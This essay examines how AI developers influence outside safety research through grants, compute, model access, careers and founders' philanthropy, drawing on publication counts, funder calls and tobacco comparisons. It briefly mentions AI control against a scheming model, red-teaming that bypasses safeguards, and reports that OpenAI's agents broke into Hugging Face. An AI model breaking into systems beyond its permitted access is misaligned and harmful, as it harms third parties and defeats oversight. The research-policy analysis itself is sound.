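AI developers do much of the best-known safety research themselves, and the topics they choose give some idea of what outside research they are likely to favour. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts by topic 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about better ways to use human feedback in training, 19 about mechanistic interpretability, ten about making models robust to unusual inputs, and nine about testing for dangerous abilities. The remaining 11 covered five other topics. None were about risks from interactions between AI systems or about "control", which means limiting the damage a model can do even if it is working against its developer.

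Delaney and colleagues explained the pattern partly by how each kind of research might improve a company's reputation, its ability to comply with regulation or the usefulness of its products. Training on human feedback offers such benefits because it makes a chatbot less offensive and more helpful. They expected companies to gain little additional incentive to study three topics with few or no papers: interactions between AI systems, systems designed to be safe from the start, and model organisms.

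That expectation has not held up well for model organisms, which Anthropic now lists, along with control, among the research areas for its fellows. The 2024 count is therefore a poor guide to what developers neglect in 2026. It also excluded unpublished work and covered only technical research on building safe systems, so it cannot show whether companies neglected research on systems already in use.

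In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked directly at harms in use. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, from January 2020 to March 2025, by authors at five companies and six American universities. With the help of a language model, they classed 1,178 as research on safety and reliability, 383 from companies and 795 from universities. Company research concentrated on alignment (getting models to behave as intended) and on testing, mostly before release. Research on ethics and bias was much more prominent at universities.

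Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words associated with eight kinds of high-risk use or harm. They found such words in 4 per cent of companies' generative AI papers and 6 per cent of universities'. Most generative AI research is not about harm, so low figures alone are not proof of neglect, and the comparison between companies and universities is more informative. The table divides each paper among its authors' institutions, as the study did, and adds rates per 1,000 generative AI papers.

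| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Hiring, marketing and advertising | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
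| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Nearly all of the gap comes from medicine, misinformation and finance. Companies published at about twice the universities' rate on errors, which make a product less useful to paying customers. The rates were similar on persuasion, auditing and copyright, where a company might have most to lose from an unwelcome finding, although the numbers are too small to be sure. No paper from either group on persuasion and similar behaviour dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

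Strauss and colleagues attribute the pattern to commercial incentives and to a belief among researchers that catastrophic risk matters most. Their counts cannot distinguish these explanations from a simpler one, that university researchers have more colleagues in medical schools and social science departments. The peer-reviewed version appeared in 2026, but its data also end in March 2025.

### The wider field in 2026

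More recent counts cover the whole field, in which developers' papers are a minority. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify the 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to mid-2026. It counted 2,328 safety papers, including 657 on interpretability, 457 on training models to be aligned and 298 on resisting deliberate attacks. Only 26 were on policy and governance and eight on strategy and forecasting, together about 1.5 per cent of the safety papers.

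These are technical conferences, and someone who studies corporate boards would normally publish elsewhere. Even so, the topics are close to those developers favour, and direct funding seems unlikely to fully explain why. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with full text available, only 150 had a visible link to a safety organisation, programme or funder on the project's list. That figure is an underestimate, but most of the growth apparently came from people outside the field's established institutions.

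Developers could still influence those people by example. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities. A doctoral student looking for a subject is likely to read heavily cited papers.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) found an even wider gap between research on models and research on people. The study covered 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 94 per cent relied on automated metrics. Harms that affect society directly were mentioned in 11 per cent of safety papers, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Part of that difference comes from the definitions. Silva had a language model put each paper in one category, with discrimination and privacy loss under ethics, and misalignment, misuse and catastrophe under safety,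 so papers about harm to particular groups were likely to be classed as ethics.

*Brainrot* (2026), which argues that researchers overlook addiction and the loss of human skills, used a broader definition of safety. It classed about 12 per cent of the 2025 papers at the conferences it examined as safety research, roughly twice the share in the other two counts. Discrimination and hate speech was one of its two largest topics. The definition of safety therefore partly determines how neglected the harms to present users appear, and a developer that funds "safety research" can choose that definition.

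### Comparing calls for outside research

Calls for proposals show a funder's agenda more directly than published papers do, because researchers read them before deciding what to work on. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs the Alignment Project. AISI's *Our priority research areas* limits the project to two problems: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them.

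Philanthropic funders' calls are harder to compare with these, but ARM Fund, which funds safety research, names the subjects it thinks companies favour and neglect in an undated appeal, *The case for independent AI safety funding*. In the table, "not named" means only that a subject is missing from the published list. OpenAI and Anthropic present their lists as examples, so they could accept projects on other subjects.

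| Research subject | OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Anthropic Fellows Program | UK Alignment Project | ARM Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising very capable systems | Named, for AI agents | Named | Within its two problems | Considers it a company priority |
| Robustness | Named | Named | Eligible if it serves either problem | Says companies neglect it |
| Interpretability | Not named | Named | Eligible if it serves either problem | Says companies neglect work on small models |
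| Tests of models | Named | Not named | Named, as benchmark design | Considers tests for dangerous abilities a company priority |
| Harm to present users | Partly, under ethics and privacy | Possible under an economics and policy track | Outside its two problems | Not named |
| How AI companies are governed | Not named | Possible under the same track | Outside its two problems | Not named, but wants outsiders free to criticise companies |
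| Slowing AI development | Not named | Not named | Outside its two problems | Not named |

OpenAI's list of topics covers harm to present users most broadly, and its separate grant on AI and children also addresses such harm. Anthropic's economics and policy track, one of five according to Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* (2026), might have room for a study of how AI affects jobs. None of the programmes has an obvious place for research on whether a company's safety staff can really stop a release, or on how governments could verify a pause in training.

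Developers' money is not the only cause of those gaps, because the government programme has them too and is narrower on present harms than OpenAI's fellowship. Governments have their own reasons for avoiding research on a slowdown, and an institute set up for technical work will ask for technical proposals. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* lists cryptography, computational complexity theory and cognitive science among the programme's priorities.

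The British programme is not fully independent of developers either. Its first round gave £27 million to 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI committed about £5.6 million to the programme, equal to roughly a fifth of that round, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also supported it (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*). UK AISI's research agenda suggested that applicants look at lists from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research for further ideas.

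A company's priorities can end up in a public programme this way without anyone applying pressure, much as the sugar industry's report ended up in the dental institute's call. The resemblance is limited, since AISI named its sources and included an independent one. The Alignment Project also says it deliberately chose areas the AI safety community underrates, so it was trying to complement existing work.

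The ARM Fund's claims about neglect call for some caution because it seeks donations for independent research and so has reason to emphasise what companies leave out. It lists adversarial robustness as neglected, but robustness was the third-largest topic among the company papers that Delaney and colleagues counted.

### Adding research and displacing it

Funding one topic does not necessarily reduce research on another. Suppose a field has 50 researchers on topic A, which a developer likes, and 50 on topic B, which it does not. The developer then pays for 30 more people to work on A.

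| | Researchers on A | Researchers on B | B's share of the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the grants | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| All 30 come from outside the field | 80 | 50 | 38% |
| 20 of the 30 come from topic B | 80 | 30 | 27% |

Suppose 50 researchers work on topic B, and new grants fund 30 people to work on topic A. If all 30 come from outside the field, the grants add research, and topic B keeps its 50 researchers. If 20 of the 30 come from topic B, the grants displace research, because B loses two-fifths of its researchers and the field gains only ten people. B's share of the field falls in both cases, so a falling share alone doesn't show that anyone has abandoned the subject.

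Displacement can also occur before anyone enters the field. Suppose all 30 recipients are new graduates, and 20 of them would have chosen B without the developer's funding. B still has 50 researchers, but would otherwise have had 70. Counting researchers before and after the grants would miss this loss, because B has 50 both times. Detecting it would require finding out what the recipients would have done without the grants, for example by following applicants who narrowly missed a place.

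Safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of Silva's sample in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, overtaking ethics papers, but the three conferences devoted to ethics and society show no sign of having shrunk as safety expanded. They accepted 138 papers in 2020 and 459 in 2025, growing slightly faster than the sample as a whole. Some of their papers may be about safety, however, and the conferences might have grown even more without competition for researchers.

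Funding one research topic is more likely to displace another when both need the same scarce resource. A developer's money can add to total research funding, but a professor who spends a year on a developer's question has a year less for others. OpenAI's invitation to social scientists could bring new people into safety research. It could also draw them away from studying harms to users, unless they continue that work as fellows.

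Some funders ask for research that would not otherwise happen. One is the Challenge Fund, another grant programme at UK AISI, which awards between £50,000 and £200,000 per project. This requirement helps prevent duplication, but even an entirely new project can displace other work if the researcher drops that work to do it.

In the dental case, the size of the main funder mattered more than the size of the industry's grants. The sugar foundation spent very little on Project 269, which used a few monkeys in London and diverted almost nothing from American research on food. The potential loss was much larger once a similar agenda guided the institute that paid for most American dental research. By the same reasoning, a gap in a developer's fellowship matters less if another substantial funder is willing to support the neglected question.

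### Whether developers know best which problems are pressing

Developers can reply that they favour certain questions because they understand the problems better than anyone else. They work with new models before the public does, and they have records of what millions of users ask, reports of what went wrong and staff who can find out why. An outsider without this information may spend a year on a fault that the next model will not have. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports interviews with experts on AI safety and ethics, who worried about the rigour and neutrality of industry research. It nonetheless emphasises the value of companies' data from real use and their talented researchers.

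This defence is strongest for research on technical faults in the newest models. It also applies to developers' choice of topics such as the supervision of AI agents, because OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face. A committee of academics without access to those agents might have taken longer to see the problem.

Strauss and colleagues found that companies publish relatively less than universities on harms from AI use in medicine, misinformation and finance. If companies' knowledge of real use guided their published research, one would expect the opposite. Companies may study these subjects privately, and they can have good reasons to keep some safety research secret, such as preventing attackers from learning how a safeguard works. But outsiders then cannot tell whether a company has judged a problem minor or has studied it and withheld the results.

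The history of research on AI control also suggests that developers don't always know best which questions to study. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on control in 2024, when academics and civil society groups were already exploring it. Anthropic has since made it a priority for its fellows. The company deserves credit for taking up a good idea from elsewhere, but work on control would have started later if the field had followed only developers' published priorities in 2022.

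An industry that knows its product well may still not want others to study it, and its advice may not reflect what it knows. The tobacco companies on the Tobacco Working Group kept some of their most relevant knowledge to themselves. The sugar foundation knew of Jenkins's doubts about the enzyme and the vaccine before it advised the government to pursue both.

Developers' knowledge is a better reason for them to share information than to choose the research questions. A company that noticed many users asking its chatbot for medical advice could publish the figures, with personal details removed, and let medical researchers decide what to investigate. Kearns and her co-authors take a similar position on the food industry. They think it might usefully contribute data about its products but should have no influence over public health research priorities.

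That rule may be too strict for AI safety, where a suggestion from someone who has watched a model fail can save an outside researcher months of work. The rule is most persuasive for research on how companies are governed and whether AI development should slow down. A developer has no special technical insight into whether governments should restrain it, and it has more at stake in the answer than almost anyone else.

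## Dependence: money, computing, model access and careers

A researcher or organisation is dependent on a supporter if it could not continue its work without them. The best measure of dependence is how much work would stop if the supporter withdrew and how hard it would be to find a replacement. AI developers can make outsiders dependent on them through money, computing, model access and the hope of a job. Of these, only money is certain to appear in an organisation's accounts.

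A hypothetical safety group runs ten projects, each costing $200,000 a year. A developer gives it $200,000 and access to unreleased models, which eight of the projects need. A foundation gives it $1 million, and small donors provide the remaining $800,000.

| What the group loses | Share of its budget | Projects that stop | Who could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's money | 10% | 1 of 10 | Any donor |
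| The foundation's money | 50% | 5 of 10 | Any donor, though it might take several |
| The developer's model access | 0% | 8 of 10 | Only the developer |

According to its accounts, the group gets most of its money from the foundation, but the developer could harm it more by ending its access to the model. A year's savings would let the group keep working while it looked for a new donor. Savings cannot buy access to a model that one company controls.

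A research group that depends on a supporter has a reason to avoid offending it, even if nobody has made a threat. This dependence is not the same as capture, because the supporter may never use its power, and researchers may accept the risk and publish what they like.

### Money and the comparison with Big Tobacco

Tobacco companies sometimes withdrew support from people who displeased them. Imperial Tobacco funded an annual conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty until law students there helped to bring criminal charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) uses this case and others to compare the tobacco industry's funding of universities with that of large technology companies.

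"The Grey Hoodie Project" identifies four things that tobacco companies gained by funding universities: a responsible public image, influence over universities' decisions, influence over scientists' questions, and a way to find sympathetic academics. It then looks for the same pattern in technology. To measure how far company money reached, it searches the websites and CVs of tenure-track research professors in computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for links to 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

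A professor counted as directly funded if they had ever won a grant or award from one of the companies. A broader measure also counted company funding during graduate or postdoctoral work, and any past employment, including internships and consulting.

| Professors | Directly funded, of those with known funding | Directly funded, of all | Any financial tie, of those with known history | Any financial tie, of all |
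|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science (267) | 52% | 29% | 84% | 47% |
| Working on AI (135) | 58% | 36% | 88% | 56% |
| With a paper on AI ethics (49) | 58% | 39% | 97% | 65% |

The higher percentages exclude professors whose websites gave too little information. For direct funding, that was 118 of the 267. The true share would be 29 per cent if none of those 118 had received company money and 73 per cent if all of them had. The four universities are also among the richest and most prominent in the field, and Abdalla and Abdalla warn against generalising from them to all academics.

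Professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely than other AI professors to have had direct company funding. This suggests that the companies were supporting AI research in general rather than singling out potential critics. But a critic who needs company money has the same reason to be cautious whatever the companies intended.

The study measures contact with companies better than dependence on them. It counts a professor who won a Google award eight years ago the same as one whose whole laboratory runs on Google's money. Tenured professors keep their salaries when a grant ends, but the doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers they employ may lose theirs. Abdalla and Abdalla overstate their findings when they write that 58 per cent of AI ethics faculty are "looking to Big Tech for money", because that figure represents 19 of 33 people and includes past awards.

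Abdalla and Abdalla are more careful about the analogy itself, which they call "polarizing and imperfect". Technology companies have, by most accounts, done more good than harm, and it is much harder to show that a recommendation algorithm has damaged a democracy than that smoking has killed someone. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that the companies' money can influence academics regardless of intent. They do not claim that the companies set out to do this, because they had no internal documents like those from the tobacco lawsuits.

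They also admit that they chose the tobacco comparison partly for its emotional force. Early readers insisted that peer review was enough to protect computer science, and took the problem more seriously once tobacco came up. The comparison may well help people notice a conflict of interest, but their reaction to it is not evidence of how serious the conflict is.

Another important difference for safety research is the need for access to the companies' systems. Abdalla and Abdalla note that without it, critical work on those systems is nearly impossible. They would accept industry money for some technical problems but want researchers who study the companies' effects on society to be financially independent. AI safety research does not fit neatly into either category, because a technical test of a model can also show that the company should not have released it.

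### Computing and careers

University researchers who refuse a company's money may still need its help because they lack computing power. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson traced how far AI research had shifted from universities towards industry. MIT Sloan quotes Thompson as saying the research confirmed a worry that academics would "get priced out".

Industry produced 11 per cent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 per cent in 2021. In image recognition, industry's models in 2021 were on average 29 times bigger than universities'. The proportion of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry co-author rose less, from 22 per cent in 2000 to 38 per cent in 2020.

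Industry still leads in building models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models from 2025, of which companies produced 87, companies and universities together five, and universities alone one. The list is hand-picked and favours record-breaking and widely cited systems, so it is a poor measure of the many smaller models that academics build for their own experiments.

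Money only partly explains the gap in computing between academia and industry. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that running a large cluster of processors takes specialised engineering skills, which a grant of computing credits does not supply, and that doctoral students usually work alone or in small teams. The paper also notes that academic research is more varied than industry's and does not always need large amounts of computing. The gap therefore matters much more for some safety questions than others. Academics may be unable to study how a large model is trained, for example, but studying how people use it costs very little.

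Computing resembles money when it is the only thing a researcher lacks. A researcher who loses a developer's credits can rent processors from another company if the experiments run on an open-weight model and someone else will pay. If the credits work only on the developer's own service, the researcher may also have to rewrite the experiment.

Jobs in industry are harder to replace with a grant. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that about 21 per cent of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry in 2004, and almost 70 per cent in 2020. *AI in Academia* (Boston, 2026), a summary of the latest AI Index, reports that the share peaked at 77 per cent in 2022. By 2024, according to Stanford HAI, it had fallen to about 63 per cent and academia's share had reached 32 per cent.

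Companies hired about as many new AI PhDs in 2024 as in 2022. Stanford HAI says the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22 per cent over those two years, and that all of the growth went to academia. For every 100 graduates in 2022 there were 122 in 2024, and companies hired about 77 in each year. Stanford HAI also says the share going to industry "stayed flat", but these figures suggest that the share fell while the number stayed flat.

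A doctoral student who expects to look for a job in industry has a reason to consider how employers will view a paper. "Industry" includes far more than the few companies that train the most capable models, so the 63 per cent overstates how many graduates join an AI developer. Competition between employers also weakens this pressure, since a paper that embarrasses OpenAI might impress Anthropic. A developer that wants to find its models' faults should also value someone who is good at finding them. A paper that argues for stopping the whole industry lacks this appeal to employers, and the student who writes it may have to rely on universities, governments or charities for a career.

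### Account bans and the safe-harbour proposal

Anyone who tests a model through an ordinary customer account can lose that account. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid customers to bypass a model's safeguards or ask for dangerous material, but researchers have to try both to find out whether the safeguards work. A developer has good reason to block people who repeatedly ask for malicious code, and may not be able to tell a researcher from a criminal. In the United States, researchers may also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against unauthorised access to computers.

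*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) sets out two commitments developers could make to protect good-faith researchers. (Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Under the legal commitment, a developer would promise not to sue or threaten these researchers. It would treat their work as authorised under the computer fraud law, waive any terms of service that conflicted with it, and make their good faith known if someone else sued them.

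Under the technical commitment, the developer would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer a transparent appeal when it suspended one, and reinstate accounts it had suspended by mistake. It would also run a research access programme in which independent reviewers considered proposals promptly. The most important promise for researchers' dependence on the developer is that it would not limit research because the work "may be against the interests of our company".

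These commitments would protect only researchers who followed the developer's own vulnerability disclosure policy. A company could therefore make both promises but write narrow rules about which tests qualified. A researcher who won an appeal after three months might also find that the company had replaced the model. And the commitments would not give researchers any more access to a model than customers have.

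It is unclear how many developers have adopted both commitments since 2024. OpenAI's agreements with four organisations in the autumn of 2026 give those organisations much deeper access than a safe harbour would, but they do not help a doctoral student with an ordinary account. A negotiated agreement can also increase dependence, because an organisation that builds its research around a developer's internal systems has more to lose than one that can switch to another company's API.

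Open-weight models make researchers somewhat less dependent on developers for access, because a developer cannot take back a copy that researchers have already downloaded. According to Stanford HAI, unrestricted open weights were the second most common form of release for notable models in 2025, after API access. But 80 of the 95 models came without their training code, and the most capable models were the least transparent. Researchers can use an open-weight model to study a general fault such as deceptiveness, but not to check whether a particular closed model has that fault.

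### The Facebook election studies

Social media provides the clearest example of rigorous research done while a company controlled access. In 2020 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let a group of outside academics study the platforms' effects on that year's American presidential election. Their experiments were larger than any they could have run without the company. For *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (2024), the researchers randomly chose some of 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the vote.

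Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) says that the company did not pay the outside researchers and that they had "full operational and intellectual independence". Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin–Madison professor who watched the whole process as an independent observer, judged the studies rigorous, carefully checked and ethical.

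In a *Science* article quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Wagner nevertheless concluded that the project was not a model for future work between companies and universities, because its "independence by permission" depended on Meta. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape political views* reports that he also found flaws in the process, although Meta mostly kept its promises.

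The academics did not depend on Meta for money, but they could not have run the experiment without its support, because nobody else could have changed what thousands of people saw on Facebook. A team that doubted the results could reanalyse whatever data Meta shared, but it would also need Meta's permission to run a similar experiment at another election.

In its announcement of the results, Meta quoted Wagner's summary that hiding reshared posts from users did not reduce polarisation during the election and left them knowing less about politics. The finding suited Meta, but that is no reason to think it wrong. However, the public can see only the studies that the company allowed, and cannot tell which others it would have refused.

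The project's delays should not count as evidence of interference either. The team first planned to publish in the summer of 2021, but the first papers appeared in July 2023. The journalist Ingram reports that the lead researchers blamed the time it took to sort and analyse the data, and that the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021 also extended the project.

citap, in *The 2020 election on Facebook*, draws the practical lesson that researchers need regular access to platform data "without an elaborately negotiated invitation". It praises the team but objects that oversight of technology companies should not be limited to elite researchers based in the United States. A company that chooses its partners by reputation may get excellent work from them, yet still leave out people who would have asked something different.

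### Anthropic's wealth and the philanthropies that fund safety research

A safety group can refuse money from every developer and still rely on donors whose wealth comes from one. This concern centres on Anthropic, because many of its founders, employees and early investors are committed to charitable giving, and some have close ties to the main funders of AI safety research.

The sums grew sharply in late 2026. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report from November, says Anthropic's shares began trading at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the initial public offering price.

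Anthropic had also promised 5 per cent of its shares, or about $75 billion at that valuation, to a new Public Benefit Fund. About half of its employees take part in a programme that matches the shares they pledge to charity, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new ‘public benefit’ fund* (2026). The company estimates that all these sources total roughly 20 per cent of its shares, which would be worth about $300 billion.

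Much of this money is not available yet. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and the share price may be very different by then. No one has said how much will go to AI safety rather than to other causes, such as global health or animal welfare. But even a small fraction would be large for this field. One-thousandth of $300 billion is $300 million, ten times what FAR.AI, one of the better-funded safety nonprofits, raised in commitments during 2025.

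The Public Benefit Fund will be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, according to *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. A safety group that took a grant from it would therefore be taking money directly from a developer, and the rules about who chooses the grants would matter as much as they do for a fellowship. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, but in October it had not yet published details of who would govern the fund.

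Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a less direct case. It has directed more than $8 billion to causes including AI safety since 2014. Its founders are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who was an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. KSL reports that a spokesperson told *The New York Times* the couple had moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit from it personally.

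Some ties are personal. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Transformer discloses in the same passage that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that most of Coefficient Giving's money has so far come from the Moskovitz and Tuna fortune. A collapse in Anthropic's share price would therefore be unlikely to force it to close. But the article also reports that people expect Coefficient Giving to be one of the two main channels for the new AI wealth, alongside the OpenAI Foundation. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, has said that it may grow a lot but that he does not expect it to be "overwhelmingly dominant".

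The couple's transfer of their shares removed one conflict of interest but may have left another. If the nonprofit keeps the shares, the amount it can give away will still rise and fall with Anthropic's value. Groups it funds could therefore reduce their own funding by campaigning successfully for strict limits on Anthropic. For example, if a donor held half its wealth in Anthropic shares and gave away a fixed proportion of its wealth each year, a 40 per cent fall in the share price would cut its grants by 20 per cent.

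That incentive is weak for any single research group, because few safety papers will affect the value of a $1.5 trillion company. More plausibly, donors who have spent years at Anthropic, or among people who work there, will tend to favour research that fits the company's view of safety. They could do this with complete sincerity, since a proposal to study how Anthropic might build powerful models safely would seem sensible to them, and a proposal to stop Anthropic from building them might seem misguided.

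### Whether several funders are enough

The usual remedy for dependence on one donor is to find more donors. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), FAR.AI announced that its funding commitments came mainly from five sources: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund. It said that diverse funding would help it stay independent and withstand changes in funders' priorities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers, supports the AI Safety Fund.

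Counting funders can exaggerate how independent they are of one another. A recipient with five equal funders would lose 20 per cent of its money if one withdrew. But if the wealth of two came from AI companies, a crash in AI shares could threaten 40 per cent at once, and both might dislike the same research. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two large charitable funders as exposed to "the same volatile source at the same time".

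Some organisations formally limit their reliance on particular funders. GiveWell (2017), which recommends charities and shares its origins with Coefficient Giving, caps support from Coefficient Giving and its partner foundation Good Ventures at 20 per cent of its operating expenses. If both withdrew, GiveWell would have to replace or cut at most a fifth of its running costs, which would be difficult but survivable. The cap doesn't cover the much larger sums that Coefficient Giving provides for the programmes GiveWell recommends. A safety group could adopt a similar rule for donations, but it would not help if a developer withdrew the group's access to a model.

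Refusing developers' money removes one means of pressure and makes a group's criticism more credible, but the group may still need developers' permission to do its research. The Facebook researchers took no money and still needed Meta's permission. METR likewise needs developers to give it access to the unreleased models it evaluates.

Researchers sometimes criticise the organisations that fund them. Abdalla and Abdalla wrote that the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre that gets about a third of its money from industry, had stayed largely quiet about ethical issues involving its funders. Mohamed Abdalla was receiving funding from the institute at the time. He had also been an intern at Google, which would have counted as a financial tie under his own broader measure.

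*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, in the newsletter itbb, describes a similar case in AI safety. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates developers' safety practices, gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment round in Anthropic. It has nonetheless lowered Anthropic's score three times, most recently to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. Anthropic still ranks first among the companies SaferAI rates. The lower scores are some evidence that SaferAI does not simply protect Anthropic, but an unconnected group might have scored it lower still or ranked it differently.

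Examples like these show that dependence does not always silence researchers, but they can't tell us how often it does, because there is no paper to count when a researcher decides not to criticise a supporter.

### What would show self-censorship

A researcher can have good reason to hold back criticism even if retaliation is unlikely. Suppose each critical paper carries a 5 per cent chance that a developer will withdraw access. One such paper is probably worth the risk, but over ten papers the chance of losing access at least once is about 40 per cent. In the example of the group with ten projects, losing access would stop eight of them. A group that planned to work for many years might therefore soften its criticism without anyone at the developer asking it to.

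No known study has measured how often AI safety researchers hold back in this way. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told scientists to "strike a positive tone", but these scientists were the company's own employees. They acknowledge that the Vector Institute's silence is ambiguous, since an institute may have other reasons not to comment on its funders. In its account of Coefficient Giving, itbb found no evidence that Karnofsky's position at Anthropic had directly influenced any grants, but this doesn't show whether grant applicants hold back because they know about his position.

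Drafts could provide direct evidence. If papers regularly became milder after a developer had read them, and no factual correction explained the change, that would strongly suggest pressure or caution. Researchers could also compare how the same people write about similar faults in a supporter's models and in a rival's. Comparing a group's work before and after it gains deeper access would help too, but the results would need careful interpretation. The group might become less critical because it fears losing that access, or because it has learned that the developer's safeguards are better than it had thought.

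Surveys could reveal whether researchers have left studies unwritten, but people may not admit to self-censorship even when a survey is anonymous. An established technique avoids asking them directly. Half the participants see four harmless statements and report only how many apply to them. The other half see the same four plus a fifth, such as "I have dropped or softened a finding because I feared losing access to a model." If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.3, about 20 per cent of researchers have probably done so, and nobody can tell which ones.

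Such a survey would need many participants. If answers typically varied by about one statement from person to person, two groups of 100 would give a margin of error of roughly 28 percentage points either way, too wide to distinguish 20 per cent from zero. With 400 in each group, it would still be about 14 points. The AI safety field may be just large enough for a survey of that size, but the people with the deepest access to developers' models work at a few organisations and are too few for this method.

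## Whether developer-funded work adds to safety capacity

Researchers might reasonably accept some dependence on AI developers if the resulting work adds to safety capacity, meaning the people, methods and findings that make it more likely that someone will find and prevent dangerous AI behaviour. A long list of publications is not enough to show that it does, because papers can be wrong or ignored. Even when a paper is correct and influential, the developer's funding may have added little if another funder would have paid for the work.

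### Five tests of usefulness

Funded research is fully useful if it meets five conditions. Its results are valid and reproducible. They would not have existed without the funding, a condition known as additionality. People other than the sponsor can use the results, and someone has adopted them. The researchers have also published adverse findings as well as welcome ones.

A project can pass some of these tests and fail others. Baruj Benacerraf's Nobel-winning immunology was sound, for example, but much of it would probably have gone ahead without the tobacco council's money. A safety method can be sound and free for anyone to use, yet go unused because it makes a product slower.

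The tests also need different kinds of evidence. Anyone with the right equipment can check a result by repeating the experiment, and adoption usually leaves traces in software or company documents. Additionality is much harder to establish, because it depends on what people would have done without the money.

### OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

In 2023 OpenAI and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt offered outside researchers $10 million for work on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. *Superalignment Fast Grants*, OpenAI's announcement of the programme, did not state how much each partner would pay. Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for computing and research costs. OpenAI particularly wanted people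 who had never worked on alignment, and it promised decisions within four weeks of the closing date.

One of the topics was weak-to-strong generalisation, in which researchers train a strong model on the imperfect judgements of a weaker supervisor, then test whether it learns the intended task or copies the supervisor's mistakes. The weak supervisor represents people, who may one day have to oversee systems they cannot fully understand. OpenAI also asked for work on interpretability, including a possible lie detector for AI, and on using AI to help people check the output of other AI systems.

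OpenAI funded 50 of 2,700 proposals, according to the University of Virginia, where the computer scientist Yu Meng received $200,000. If OpenAI and Schmidt spent the full $10 million, the average award was also $200,000. Meng planned to test how models can learn from incomplete, ambiguous or inconsistently labelled data, and to compare training data produced by people and by AI. This could help people supervise systems whose work they can only partly check. It could also make models better at learning from messy data, which a company would want for commercial reasons. Sound research on this subject might therefore improve AI's capabilities as much as people's ability to control it.

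The University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) describes another grant, from OpenAI to Oxford, to pay for the doctoral student Constantin Venhoff to study the internal reasoning of language models in a project led by Professor Philip Torr.

OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team behind these awards in May 2024, before the two universities announced them. Virginia's announcement, *UVA professor receives OpenAI grant to inform next-generation AI systems* (2024), came out on 18 September, and Oxford's followed on 13 November. Both universities described the research as still to come, so the closure apparently did not cancel these two projects, but it did remove the people at OpenAI who had the most reason to read the results and build on them.

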